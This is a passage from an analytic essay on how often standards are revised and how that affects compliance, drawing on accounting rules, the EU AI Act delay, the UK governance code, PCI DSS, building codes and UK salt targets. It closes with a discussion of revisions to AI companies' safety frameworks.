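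For firms in general, the best-known estimate comes from *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (Gulen and Ion, 2016). It uses an index created by Baker, Bloom and Davis (2013), which is based mainly on how often newspapers mention economic policy uncertainty and which they checked by having people read 4,300 articles. When the index doubles, firms' quarterly investment rates fall by about 8.7% on average, according to Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017). The effect deepens over four or five quarters and can last for eight, after which firms catch up over two to three years. It is stronger where investment is harder to reverse, as the theory predicts.

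The index is national and tends to rise in bad times, when firms would cut investment anyway, so some of the effect may have other causes. Elections for governor avoid part of this problem because their dates are set in advance. Candace Jens studied 8,200 American firms from 1984 to 2008 and found that they cut capital spending by an average of 5% before an election in their home state, and by up to 15% if the race was close, according to Tulane University's Freeman School of Business.

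Dolls and colleagues assigned the uncertainty at random. In February 2026 they asked 830 German manufacturers how likely they would be to make a hypothetical investment in cutting emissions. Each firm saw five scenarios, which varied the expected carbon price from €50 to €200 a ton and the range around it from zero to plus or minus 100%. Firms answered on an eleven-point scale, recentered to run from −5 to +5. The average answer was +1.00 with no uncertainty and −0.32 with the widest range. Widening the range from zero to 100% reduced firms' willingness to invest almost as much as raising the price from €50 to €200 increased it. They estimated that each percentage point of uncertainty offset about €1.40 of expected price.

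Firms in this experiment held back even though the price was as likely to end up above the average as below it. Similarly, an organization might delay complying with AI guidance even if it thought the next version was as likely to make compliance easier as harder.

Firms that saw a high risk of the government reversing its climate policy also responded only about half as strongly to the price. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so firms that distrust the policy may differ in other ways. Still, this finding suggests that rewards for following guidance would work less well if organizations doubted that the guidance would last.

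Doubt about a policy seems to reduce the spending tied to that policy rather than investment in general. Frankfurt School (2026) reports that the green share of German firms' capital spending fell from 16% to 10.4% after a ruling that made the government's commitments look unreliable, while overall investment continued at moderate levels. Because this compares spending before and after the ruling, other changes in the same period could have contributed to the drop.

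It is less clear which firms wait. *Economic Policy Uncertainty and Firm-Level Investment* finds no apparent effect on roughly the largest 20% of listed firms. But in a 2017 survey by the Cologne Institute for Economic Research, 9.1% of German companies said they had postponed investment because of energy policy, compared with 36.2% of those with a turnover above €50 million (Clean Energy Wire's *Energy policy uncertainty delays some companies' investments in Germany* (2017)). Large firms may have had more investments to postpone, and the survey did not measure how much money was involved.

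Following AI guidance costs much less than building a wind farm, and most of the expense is staff time, so the percentages from these studies shouldn't be applied to it. The effect probably runs in the same direction for work tied to one version of the guidance, but a company that delays reading new guidance may just be busy.

### Firms that invest anyway

The best evidence on compliance spending suggests the opposite. In May 2014 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules, issued a new standard on when companies may record revenue. In February 2016 it issued another that required companies to put operating leases, such as office rentals, on their balance sheets. Public companies had several years to prepare, and the board gave them an extra year for the revenue standard.

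In a Boston College doctoral thesis, *Accounting Standards Updates, Investments in Accounting Information Systems, and Firms' Internal Information*, Gelsomin (2022) examined whether companies used this time to upgrade their information systems. American companies have to disclose each quarter any changes that could significantly affect their financial controls, and major upgrades show up in those disclosures. The thesis compares firms that the standards affected heavily with firms they affected little, over the three years before and after each announcement. The years studied after each announcement end before firms had to comply, so any spending in them came early.

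Firms with one standard deviation more exposure to the standards became 12% more likely to disclose an upgrade. Put more simply, the share of quarters in which an affected firm disclosed an upgrade rose by 1.7 percentage points relative to other firms, when the average was 3%. The increase is proportionally large, but most firms still disclosed no upgrade. It peaked in the second year after the announcement, which fits with firms needing time to read the standard and work out what they lacked.

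Many of these upgrades went beyond revenue or leases. Some firms bought systems that link purchasing, sales, personnel and reporting. Firms that upgraded went on to report fewer serious control weaknesses and announce their earnings sooner. One explanation is that a new standard already forces a firm to set up a project team and document its processes, which makes a wider upgrade cheaper to add. A revision of AI guidance could prompt similar work, such as replacing scattered spreadsheets with one register of AI systems.

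However, Gelsomin cites a count of only 15 early adopters of the lease standard among 2,307 firms. So companies invested in the reusable part early and left the version-specific part until the deadline, much as the rule recommends.

The accounting case differs from AI guidance in ways that make early investment more attractive. The standards were binding, and the board had debated them in public for years, so firms knew roughly what was coming and that they couldn't avoid it. Preparation also took a long time. Verizon, for example, spent three years and thousands of hours on the revenue standard. Most of the uncertainty is gone by the time a new standard is published. The thesis therefore shows how firms react to a revision that has been issued and has a date, and is less informative about revisions that firms merely expect.

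Khrakovsky (2025), in *Disrupting Consistency in Accounting*, studied the same two standards and found that before the new rules applied, firms also disclosed more past errors and updated more existing policies in the affected areas than in unrelated ones, although they could have waited until the new standard took effect. Lightly exposed firms did about as much as heavily exposed ones, perhaps because any new standard requires some review. There was also some evidence that unrelated areas got less attention than before. An AI team comparing two versions of a framework may likewise have less time for testing.

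Repeated amendments do not necessarily unsettle a standard. Kabir's *How has IFRS Evolved?* covers 62 maintenance projects that amended or interpreted the international accounting standards between 2007 and 2022, about four a year. The standards grew longer and gained exceptions, but their setters kept stating principles and adding guidance on how to apply them. Spending on work that follows from a principle, such as keeping good records of contracts, would have kept its value through most of these changes. This is an inference, because Kabir studied the texts and not what companies spent.

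Power companies have also invested while regulation was still unsettled. Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009), in *Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied companies that made up 80% of the German power generation industry and faced an uncertain European carbon market. The companies didn't necessarily postpone their investments. Some wanted to secure resources before competitors did, some could build on resources they already had, and some were under outside pressure to act. Each of these reasons makes investing early more beneficial or waiting more harmful, and under the rule above, a large enough benefit outweighs any expected loss.

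In *Strategizing in an Unpredictable Climate* (2011), Engau and Hoffmann asked firms in many industries and countries how they were preparing for whatever climate regulation would follow the Kyoto Protocol, and sorted them into four groups. "Daredevils" relied only on offensive strategies, "coordinators" combined these with defensive ones, "hedgers" added passive ones, and "gamblers" did nothing specific about the uncertainty. Firms that perceived more uncertainty used a wider range of strategies, and firms that were more likely to be affected by regulation prepared more actively.

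Both studies describe what firms did or said they did, and using more strategies isn't the same as spending more money. A firm that is hedging might lobby, commission a report and wait, all at once. The studies are a good reason to doubt that uncertainty always stops firms from acting, but they don't refute Fabrizio's results, which are measured in megawatts.

Expecting a change can even speed up investment when early movers get to keep the old terms. *Feed-in Tariff Contract Schemes and Regulatory Uncertainty* models investors deciding when to build a renewable power plant while the government considers cutting the guaranteed price for its electricity. In the model, investors build sooner when the cut is more likely or larger. Expected revisions to AI guidance could have a similar effect if issuers let existing followers stay on the old version, though followers of voluntary guidance without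 certificates would have little to keep.

### The EU's postponement of its AI rules

The EU's AI Act is law, but companies recently had a clear reason to expect it to change. Its strictest duties, which apply to "high-risk" systems such as software for ranking job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to start them only once it had confirmed that technical standards and guidelines were ready. According to IAPP, the duties for stand-alone systems would have started six months after that decision, and no later than December 2027. Companies didn't know whether the proposal would pass, or when the duties would start if it did.

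Negotiations nearly broke down at the end of April 2026, and EU lawmakers did not agree on a deal until 7 May (Travers Smith, *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*, 2026). The deal replaced the Commission's floating date with fixed ones. It postponed the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and gave AI built into regulated products a longer delay. The change became law on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to Ethisphere (2026), which advises companies on ethics and compliance.

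For just over eight months, companies had to decide whether to prepare for a deadline that would probably move. The law firm Proskauer advised businesses to keep working to the existing dates until the amendment was adopted. It also listed work that a delay would give them more time to do, including building inventories, classifying AI systems, assigning responsibilities and preparing documentation. Most of this work is reusable and worth starting under either date, though the documentation is the most likely to depend on the final standards.

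There is little evidence on what companies did. In April 2026, while the delay was still pending, Vision Compliance (2026) reported that 78% of organizations had taken no meaningful steps toward complying with the Act. Without a comparable figure from before the Commission's proposal, it is unclear whether these organizations were waiting or neglecting compliance. The firm also sells compliance help and drew the figure from clients who came to it for that help. In Ethisphere's benchmark of 134 organizations, ethics and compliance teams were adopting AI faster than they could document or monitor it, but this does not explain why they were behind.

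There seems to be no published survey of the same companies' preparations before and after the postponement. The most useful question would be whether companies maintained their spending on inventories while they stopped spending on documents, since that would test the rule directly.

Companies that relied on the Commission's proposed text were partly wrong about the final rules. According to Pinsent Masons, the Commission had proposed giving existing generative AI systems until February 2027 to label their output, but the final deal set the deadline two months earlier, at 2 December 2026. The deal also kept a duty for providers to register certain systems in an EU database even if they consider them exempt from the high-risk rules. Adopters of the NIST framework take the same risk if they drop a section before seeing what replaces it.

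Companies now have fixed dates, but they may still expect the duties themselves to change. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments were more cosmetic than real and mainly bought Brussels time. If enough people in Brussels come to agree, another revision could follow before December 2027, so a company reading such criticism has some reason to hold off on version-specific work again. ITPro reports that industry welcomed the deal, though it warns companies not to neglect AI governance in the meantime.

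The EU has cut back other rules more deeply. In 2025 it postponed sustainability reporting for many companies and then moved to exempt most of them. Exemption corresponds to withdrawal in the rule above. An exempted company that had bought reporting software and hired consultants early would have lost whatever part of that spending it couldn't use for investors or customers, while one that had waited would have lost nothing. This experience could affect how early companies prepare for the AI Act.

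The European case applies only partly to voluntary guidance, mainly because the benefits arrive at different times. A company gets little legal benefit from meeting the high-risk duties before they apply, so a 16-month postponement removes most of the reason to start early, even if nobody expects the text to change. A company that waits may therefore be responding to the new date rather than to uncertainty. Voluntary guidance has no such date, so its benefits, such as fewer failures or easier sales, start when an organization adopts it. They are also usually smaller than the cost of breaking a law.

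Issuers of voluntary guidance can also change it with less warning. To move its deadline, the EU needed a public proposal, agreement between two institutions and a formal vote, and companies could follow each step. Australia's government told users of its voluntary standard that more guidance was coming, but it could replace the text at any time. An organization following such guidance has to guess both whether and when it will be revised. If it guesses wrong, it can quietly stop following the guidance, which a company covered by the AI Act can't legally do with its obligations.

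## Compliance records before and after revisions

If revisions disrupt the organizations that follow a text, compliance should fall when a new version arrives and recover as they adjust. Three regimes have records long enough to check this: Britain's corporate governance code, the payment-card industry's security standard, and Britain's salt targets for food companies. Building codes could provide a fourth test, because some governments deliberately slowed their revisions, but there is hardly any data on the effects.

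The records are mixed. Fewer companies claimed full compliance with the governance code after a new edition took effect in 2019, but the share was almost as low among companies still using the old edition. Payment-card compliance rose fastest while the standard was changing about once a year, and later fell for three years while assessors checked companies against an unchanged text. Salt intake kept falling while the targets got stricter, and fell more slowly once government oversight loosened.

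### The UK Corporate Governance Code

The UK Corporate Governance Code sets out how companies listed in London should run their boards, for example by making at least half of the directors independent. Companies can reject a provision without penalty, but under the "comply or explain" system, the listing rules require them to state in their annual reports whether they followed every provision and explain any they didn't follow.

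The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the regulator that writes the code, issued a new edition every two years from 2010 to 2018. In April 2016 it tried to slow down, combining changes to the code, auditing standards and ethical standards into one package to reduce costs and committing to no further updates to the code until at least 2019, according to the FRC's *Revised UK Corporate Governance Code, Guidance on Audit Committees* (2016).

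The next edition came out in July 2018. The FRC's *Annual Review of the UK Corporate Governance Code* (2020) lists the reasons, including a continuing lack of trust in business and high-profile corporate failures. The new edition applied to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2019, so the FRC could argue that it had kept its promise. But companies that had planned on no new text before 2019 received it at least five months early.

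The accounting firm Grant Thornton reads the annual reports of the FTSE 350, the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, and counts how many claim full compliance with the UK Corporate Governance Code. Its *Corporate Governance Review 2020* (2020) is especially useful because it covers the change between editions, when companies whose financial years began before January 2019 were still reporting on the 2016 edition.

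| Review year | FTSE 350 | FTSE 100 | FTSE 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 60.6% | 74.0% | 54.1% |
| 2015 | 57.1% | 64.0% | 53.8% |
| 2016 | 62.0% | 72.0% | 57.2% |
| 2017 | 66.2% | 77.8% | 60.7% |
| 2018 | 72.0% | 74.7% | 70.7% |
| 2019 | 72.9% | 71.0% | 73.9% |
| 2020, companies on the 2016 edition | 61.1% | 70.6% | 58.1% |
| 2020, companies on the 2018 edition | 59.4% | 60.0% | 59.1% |

Compliance in the 2018 edition's first results was 13.5 percentage points below the 2019 figure. Among companies on the old edition, whose text had not changed, it was 11.8 points below. If those companies are a fair comparison group, the revision accounts for less than two points of the fall. The pandemic can't explain much of the fall in either group, because the financial years in the review ended between April 2019 and April 2020.

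The companies on the old edition may not be a fair comparison group. There were only 72 of them, against 209 on the new edition, so their figure has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. The results also differed between the FTSE 100 and the FTSE 250. In the FTSE 100, companies on the old edition claimed full compliance about as often as the whole group had in 2019, while those on the new edition were 11 points lower. That gap would fit a revision effect, but only 17 FTSE 100 companies were using the old edition. The FTSE 250 showed no such gap.

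The two groups also fell short on different requirements. Of the 72 companies on the old edition, seven (9.7%) missed its requirements for who sits on the pay committee, compared with 4.5% of all companies the year before, and 8.3% had one person as both chair and chief executive, up from 2.4%. These requirements were long-standing and the group was small, so it may have contained more companies with weak boards. The companies on the new edition struggled most with its new requirements. Of those companies, 14% declared that their chair had served longer than the new nine-year limit, 10.6% hadn't aligned executives' pensions with those of other staff, and 8.7% fell short on how long executives must hold their shares.

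The revision therefore probably lowered the rate of full compliance by between 2 and 13.5 points. A better estimate would need the 2019 results for the same 72 and 209 companies, which aren't in the review.

These figures also rely on companies' own claims, some of which were wrong. Grant Thornton found 48 companies reporting under the new edition whose chair had served more than nine years, but only 31 reported this as a departure from the code. If the other 17 all claimed full compliance, the true rate of full compliance under the new edition was about 51%. A new requirement can therefore increase symbolic compliance as well as open non-compliance.

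Full compliance is also a harsh measure, because a company that misses one provision counts the same as one that misses ten. In 2019, 95% of companies followed all 54 provisions or all but one or two, according to the FRC. A single new limit on how long a chair can serve was enough to push a well-run company out of the compliant group. The FRC says it never aimed for full compliance, and it criticized companies for ticking boxes instead of explaining how their boards work. Some of the fall could be an improvement if companies had become more honest about their exceptions, but the 2020 review found little sign of that. Only 32% of companies discussed in a meaningful way how they applied the code's principles.

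#### The recovery

Full compliance rose from 65% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, according to Grant Thornton's *FTSE 350 Boards Embrace Governance as Compliance Levels Climb*. Six years after the new edition took effect, the rate was still a few points below its 2019 peak.

Companies adjusted to some provisions faster than others. Aligning executives' pensions with those of staff was one of the most commonly missed provisions in 2020, but almost all companies complied with it by 2025. The nine-year limit on chairs was still among the three most commonly missed provisions in 2025. A board can change a pension contribution at the next pay review, but to replace a chair it has to find a new one, often during an acquisition or another event that makes it want continuity. An average adjustment time for a whole revision would hide these differences.

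Part of the rise between 2024 and 2025 may come from companies leaving the sample, which shrank from 253 to 216 after several delistings. For departures alone to raise the rate from 65% to 69%, about 22 of the 37 companies that left would need to have been less than fully compliant. At the average rate of non-compliance, about 13 would have been, so departures are unlikely to explain the whole rise.

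The FRC published its next edition on 22 January 2024, five and a half years after the last one. The FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024 Key Changes* (2024) describes a small number of targeted changes. Most applied to financial years starting from January 2025, but companies got an extra year for Provision 29, which requires directors to declare whether the company's internal controls work (FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024)). Only 1% of companies gave the detailed disclosures for Provision 29 before they had to. Like the firms facing new accounting standards, the rest left the requirements specific to the new version until the deadline, although some may have been improving their controls in the meantime.

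#### Governance codes in other countries

In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Corporate Governance Code Revisions*, Zulkafli, Hooy and Ooi try to find the best interval between revisions of governance codes. Their data cover listed companies in 35 countries from 2007 to 2014, with an average of 4.3 years between revisions. They argue that frequent revision makes companies restructure repeatedly, while infrequent revision leaves them with many changes to absorb at once. They find that companies' stock-market value relative to book value is highest at a moderate interval.

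The study is much weaker evidence than it sounds. Zulkafli and colleagues recommend revising every four years, but the turning point in their results table is five years, which matches the table's coefficients. They had no data on compliance or its cost, so they used the interval between revisions as a proxy for both. They also find that company value rises with the number of revisions a country has made. That number can only go up over time, though, and the period includes the recovery from the 2008 financial crisis. The published models control for differences between companies but don't appear to control for the year. The study is a reason to think that very short and very long intervals both have drawbacks, but not a reason to revise AI guidance every four years, because AI changes much faster than the composition of boards.

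A record like the British one would be hard to compile for AI guidance because organizations don't have to state in their annual reports whether they follow the NIST framework. A similar fall in compliance after NIST publishes its revision would therefore go unrecorded.

### Payment-card security

Any business that handles card payments has to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a detailed set of rules on matters such as encryption, passwords and security testing. The PCI Security Standards Council, founded by five card companies including Visa and Mastercard, writes the standard. The card companies enforce it through their contracts with banks, which pass the obligation on to merchants. PCI DSS is therefore less voluntary than AI guidance, but a private body decides when to change it.

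The PCI Security Standards Council (2010) announced in June 2010 that it would revise the standard every three years, because merchants, banks and others wanted more time to implement each version. The previous cycle was two years (PCI Security Standards Council, *PCI DSS 2.0 and PA-DSS 2.0 Summary of Changes*). The new cycle had eight stages, partly to keep companies from falling out of compliance on the day a new version appeared. Version 2.0, the first under the new cycle, introduced few significant changes and took effect on 1 January 2011.

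The council kept the right to make changes in the middle of a cycle and used it. Version 3.0 came out in November 2013, about three years after version 2.0, as planned. Version 3.1 followed after 17 months, mainly to deal with flaws in an old encryption protocol, version 3.2 after another 12 months, and version 3.2.1 after another 25. Version 4.0 took almost four more years. A company that relied on the official three-year interval would have been wrong about the timing of every version after 3.0.

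#### What Verizon measured

Verizon, which sells security assessments, has published compliance figures since 2010. They are better evidence than the British figures because a qualified outside assessor checks each control. The figures come from interim assessments, done before the formal yearly one, and nearly all of the organizations had passed a formal assessment before. "Full compliance" therefore means that an organization that once had every control in place still had them all at the interim assessment.

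Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) gives the figures from 2015 on. It also gives the "control gap", the average share of controls that assessors found missing. The 2012 to 2014 figures come from press coverage of earlier editions.

| Year | Version assessed | Full compliance | Control gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.0 | 7.5% | |
| 2013 | 2.0 | 11.1% | |
| 2014 | 2.0 and 3.0 | 20% | |
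| 2015 | 3.0 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 3.1 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 3.1 and 3.2 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 3.2 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 3.2 and 3.2.1 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 3.2.1 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 3.2.1 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 3.2.1 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 3.2.1 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Sources give different years for the 11.1% figure. Verizon's *2019 Payment Security Report Executive Insights* (2019) puts it in 2012, but eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014) and Tripwire's *80% of Retailers Failed Interim PCI Compliance Assessments*, which both covered Verizon's reports when they came out, put it in 2013 and give 7.5% for 2012. The table uses the eWeek and Tripwire dates. Either way, the figures start after the council lengthened its cycle, so they can't show whether the extra year helped.

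Compliance rose from 11.1% to 55.4% in the three years when the council issued versions 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, its fastest run of revisions. It then fell in every year from 2017 to 2019, around the introduction of version 3.2.1, which mostly clarified existing requirements. After a rise in 2020, it fell again in every year from 2021 to 2023, when the version didn't change. This looks like the opposite of what the disruption theory predicts, but it doesn't show that revision improves compliance, because the organizations in the data changed as much as the standard did.

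#### Changes in who was assessed

The data for 2018 were the first to include assessments by companies other than Verizon, and those assessments showed lower full compliance. That year, 69.6% of organizations in the Asia-Pacific region were fully compliant, compared with 20.4% in the Americas, so the overall figure depends heavily on how many organizations come from each region.

Verizon's *The state of compliance* (2022) says the rise in global full compliance from 27.9% in 2019 to 43.4% in 2020 was likely due to the Asia-Pacific region's share of the data, which grew from 9.3% to 23%. Verizon gives that region's full compliance as 87% in 2019. If this figure measures the same thing as the global one, compliance in the rest of the world was about 22% that year, and changing only the regional shares would have raised the global figure to about 37%, which accounts for roughly nine of the 15.5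 points. The rest looks like real improvement, mostly in the Americas.

The latest figures rest on very few organizations. In 2017 Verizon was adding about 400 assessment reports a year to its database, according to Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years*, and the data for 2018 came from 302 engagements. Verizon doesn't state the number of organizations for 2022 and 2023, but its percentages fit samples of 34 and 63. If those are the sample sizes, the fall from 32.4% to 14.3% is a change from 11 of 34 organizations to 9 of 63. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twenty. Verizon warns that the 2021 results are unreliable because there were so few assessments during the pandemic.

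The recent decline looks much less dramatic when measured by the control gap, the share of controls that assessors found missing. The gap rose from 4.0% in 2020 to 4.5% in 2023, while full compliance fell by two thirds. The average organization had nearly as many controls in place as before, but more organizations were missing a few, which is enough to fail full compliance.

#### Whether version 4.0 was to blame

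Verizon suggests that preparing for version 4.0 probably contributed to the fall in 2023 by taking staff time and attention away from maintaining the old controls. This is plausible, since companies preparing for new accounting standards also seemed to pay less attention to unrelated areas. Compliance with Requirement 12, which covers security policies, staff training and suppliers, fell from 73.5% to 63.5% between 2022 and 2023, and a busy compliance team could easily neglect those tasks.

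Other details fit less well. The share of missing controls for keeping an inventory of systems more than doubled, from 11.4% to 25.4%. Version 4.0 also requires an inventory, so a company preparing for it had good reason to keep one up to date. Regular security testing was the requirement organizations failed most often every year from 2014 to 2023, whatever the version. Organizations mostly failed at work they had to repeat every quarter, such as scanning for vulnerabilities, and these failures had little to do with new text.

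If Verizon is right, the revision worsened compliance with the old version before anyone had to follow the new one. A study that compared only the first year of each version would not detect this decline.

#### The phased start of version 4.0

The council published version 4.0 in March 2022 but accepted assessments against version 3.2.1 until 31 March 2024. The new version had 64 new requirements, of which 53 applied to everyone and 11 only to service providers. According to the timeline in *PCI DSS v4.0 Part 3* (Sutcliffe, 2023), only 13 of the 64 were mandatory as soon as an organization was assessed against version 4.0, and the other 51 were optional until 31 March 2025. Sutcliffe, who is in charge of standards at the council, answered "NO" to the question of whether the dates would change.

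Phasing makes it easier to spread the work, and the fixed dates let companies put off the 51 later requirements without guessing when they would be due. Many probably did. In the PCI Security Standards Council's *Now Is the Time for Organizations to Adopt the Future-Dated Requirements* (2024), a security assessor told merchants eight months before the deadline that "it is not early anymore".

But phasing also lengthens the time during which companies must consider two sets of rules. An organization that finished on the last permitted day spent three years catching up, which, by the adjustment-time formula, is a large part of any likely revision interval. The council issued version 4.0.1, a set of clarifications, in June 2024, nine months before the last requirements of 4.0 took effect. Version 4.0 expired at the end of that year. In June and July 2026, the council collected comments on 4.0.1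 for future changes (PCI Security Standards Council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026)).

Verizon said in 2024 that it was too early to tell whether version 4.0 would improve compliance. A fair test would compare the same organizations before and after the change and allow for version 4.0 being harder to meet. An organization whose security hadn't changed could go from full compliance to failing on 31 March 2025.

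Among AI texts, ISO/IEC 42001 is the closest match to the PCI standard, because outside auditors check compliance and a certificate can lapse. The comparison is still loose, since an assessor can mark most PCI requirements as in place or not, while much of an AI management system is a matter of judgment. The more useful lesson for AI may be about measurement. If an AI governance survey adds respondents from another region or set of companies in the same year as a revision, its results could move by ten points or more because of the new respondents alone.

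### Building codes on a longer cycle

The International Code Council, a nonprofit, publishes model building codes every three years. U.S. states and cities then decide whether to adopt the new edition, change it or keep the old one. Adopted codes bind builders, but the model codes are voluntary for states, so here the state is the organization following voluntary guidance. Its uptake is easy to observe because adoption is a public act.

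Adopters of model building codes have long wanted slower revision than issuers. The regional code bodies revised their model codes every 18 months until they merged in about 1997, but many places updated their own codes only every three years. After the model codes moved to a three-year cycle, some states began asking for a longer one. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Benefits and Challenges of a Timely Code Adoption Cycle* gives arguments for and against frequent revision. Each new edition requires training, its software may not be ready on time, and a requirement sometimes changes in one edition and changes back in the next, so builders have to retrain twice. But shorter cycles mean smaller changes each time and a shorter wait for the code to allow new products. The institute mostly favors staying current, and cites an insurance industry assessment that communities with up-to-date,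 well-enforced codes generally do better in disasters.

North Carolina is one of the states that slowed their code revisions. A 2013 law lengthened the cycle for its code on one- and two-family homes from three years to six. The state's 2012 code, based on the 2009 model edition, stayed in force until the end of 2018. Builders had one change to learn instead of two, but the new code was based on the 2015 edition, and the International Code Council had already published the 2018 one.

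In 2016 Australia switched from amending its national construction code every year to every three years. An extra amendment still took effect in July 2020, between the 2019 and 2022 editions, much as the payment-card council had issued versions mid-cycle. The 2022 edition took effect only in May 2023, and states then delayed its energy and accessibility rules by different amounts, so for a while a builder working in two states could face two versions of the code. In August 2025 the federal government announced that once the 2025 edition was finished, it would pause further changes for homes until mid-2029 to speed up housebuilding.

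None of this shows whether builders complied better. No published series of compliance rates seems to cover the years before and after the change in either place. The best-known Australian evidence is *Building Confidence*, a 2018 review by Peter Shergold and Bronwyn Weir for the country's building ministers. Two years after the longer cycle began, they found serious and widespread compliance problems, which they traced mainly to weak oversight and unclear responsibility. Most buildings finished by then had been designed under the yearly amendments, so the review isn't evidence against the longer cycle. It does suggest that the pace of revision was not the main problem.

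Any effect on the safety of buildings would also take a long time to appear, because a house built to an old code may not face a severe storm for decades. Six years without a revision is tolerable for a rule about roof fixings, but AI guidance from six years ago would predate ChatGPT. The behavior of adopters does carry over to AI. When an issuer revises faster than adopters want, they skip editions, and when it lengthens the interval, it often has to issue amendments in between.

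### Britain's salt targets

Britain's salt targets are the most encouraging case of a voluntary standard that became stricter over time. Most of the salt people eat is already in the food when they buy it, so in 2006 the Food Standards Agency, a government body, published voluntary limits for companies to meet by 2010. The limits covered about 85 food categories, such as bread, soup and breakfast cereal. In 2009 the agency replaced them with lower limits for 2012. It also surveyed salt levels in food, published the results, and ran a campaign to make the public want less salt.

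Brinsden and colleagues (*BMJ Open*, 2013) found that the average salt content of packaged supermarket bread fell from 1.23 grams per 100 grams in 2001 to 1.05 in 2006 and 0.98 in 2011. By 2011, 71% of the breads already met the 2012 limit. Average adult salt intake, estimated from surveys of sodium in urine, also fell, from 9.5 grams a day in 2000–01 to 8.1 in 2011.

The bread figures show that some of this began before the first targets, and the publicity campaign and pressure from health groups continued while the targets were in place. So the targets can't explain all of it. But compliance didn't collapse when the agency tightened them after only three years.

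This is probably partly because the agency kept the same approach and lowered the limits. A baker who had cut the salt in a loaf from 1.23 grams to 1.05 was most of the way to a limit of 1.0, so nearly all the spending on the earlier cut still helped meet the new limit. Small steps also gave customers time to get used to the taste. Australia's move from ten guardrails to six practices instead renumbered requirements that had often barely changed.

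#### After 2011

Responsibility for salt reduction moved to the Department of Health after the 2010 election, and in 2011 the targets became part of the Responsibility Deal, a partnership with industry that had little independent monitoring. Laverty and colleagues (2019), in the *Journal of Epidemiology and Community Health*, estimated that daily salt intake in England fell each year by 0.20 grams among men and 0.12 grams among women from 2003 to 2010, and by 0.11 and 0.07 grams after 2011. They estimated that the slowdown led to about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer by 2017.

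Later data fit the same pattern. Average intake was 8.0 grams a day in the 2014 survey and 8.4 in 2018–19. The difference could be due to chance, but intake clearly did not keep falling. The government's health agency reported in 2018 that industry had met just over half of the average targets set for 2017. Supermarkets had met 73% of the targets for their own products, and manufacturers 37%.

The estimate by Laverty and colleagues assumes that salt intake would have kept falling at the earlier rate. That is doubtful because companies make the easiest cuts first, salt also preserves food and affects its texture, and the national campaign had ended by then. The intake figures come from a handful of surveys, so the exact timing of the slowdown is uncertain. The disease estimates share these problems and are best read as the harm the Deal would have done if it had caused the entire slowdown.

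The government set its first targets in 2006 and replaced them in 2009, 2014 and 2020. These revisions became less frequent at about the same time as oversight loosened. Food companies may have slowed down because of the looser oversight, because the old targets were no longer demanding for those that had met them, or both. Manufacturers missed most of the 2014 targets, which is some evidence that revision alone wasn't enough.

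Almost no AI guidance could be tightened in this way. The government could lower the limit for bread because the limit was a number and officials could test a loaf from any shop without the baker's help. Most AI guidance describes processes, so a stricter version usually requires companies to set up and document another process. Guidance with measurable limits, such as the share of harmful requests a chatbot may answer, would be easier to tighten without wasting earlier work, if someone outside the company ran the test.

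## What revisions signal to the organizations that follow them

When voluntary guidance changes, the organizations that follow it learn something about its issuer as well as their new tasks. If they conclude that the issuer has learned from experience, they have a reason to update their own practice. If they conclude that it is less committed than before, they may drop the matching part of their programs. If they expect the guidance to change again soon, they will probably wait rather than put much effort into the current version.

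The best evidence on how readers can tell these apart comes from the safety frameworks of the largest AI companies. Their readers are regulators, customers and other developers, many of which modeled their own frameworks on an earlier one. This evidence applies only partly to government guidance because the companies write rules for themselves. A company may loosen a rule because it is about to break it, while an agency like NIST has no such motive.

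### Telling learning from weakening

A single change can show both learning and weakening. In October 2024 Anthropic published version 2.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which extended the interval between tests from three months to six. On its page of past versions, Anthropic (2026) reports that it had finished its latest tests three days late and extended the interval to avoid rushed work. Because Anthropic gave its reason, readers can judge whether a three-day delay justified doubling the interval.

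xAI gave its readers less to go on. Stelling and colleagues compared the February and August 2025 versions of its framework. In February xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some cases. In August it said that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications and "may" notify law enforcement. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company can simplify its public text while improving what it does internally. But xAI published no explanation, so outsiders couldn't tell whether this had happened.

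The timing of a revision also affects how believable its explanation is. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which protects its models from theft, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It activated its ASL-3 protections the same month. Anthropic called the revision minor and published a redline. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, later argued that stopping skilled employees with authorized access would have been unrealistic in the time available. He may be right, but a company that finds a rule unrealistic just as it takes effect will struggle to convince skeptics.

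Some revisions have little to do with how well the old text worked. For example, the White House's order to remove several topics from the NIST framework suggests to adopters that parts of the framework depend on who is in office.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published on 24 February 2026, has drawn all three interpretations. The earlier versions required stricter safeguards for more dangerous abilities, and Anthropic had said it would pause development or deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment and separated what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

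In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- The thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either.
- Governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
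- One company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible".

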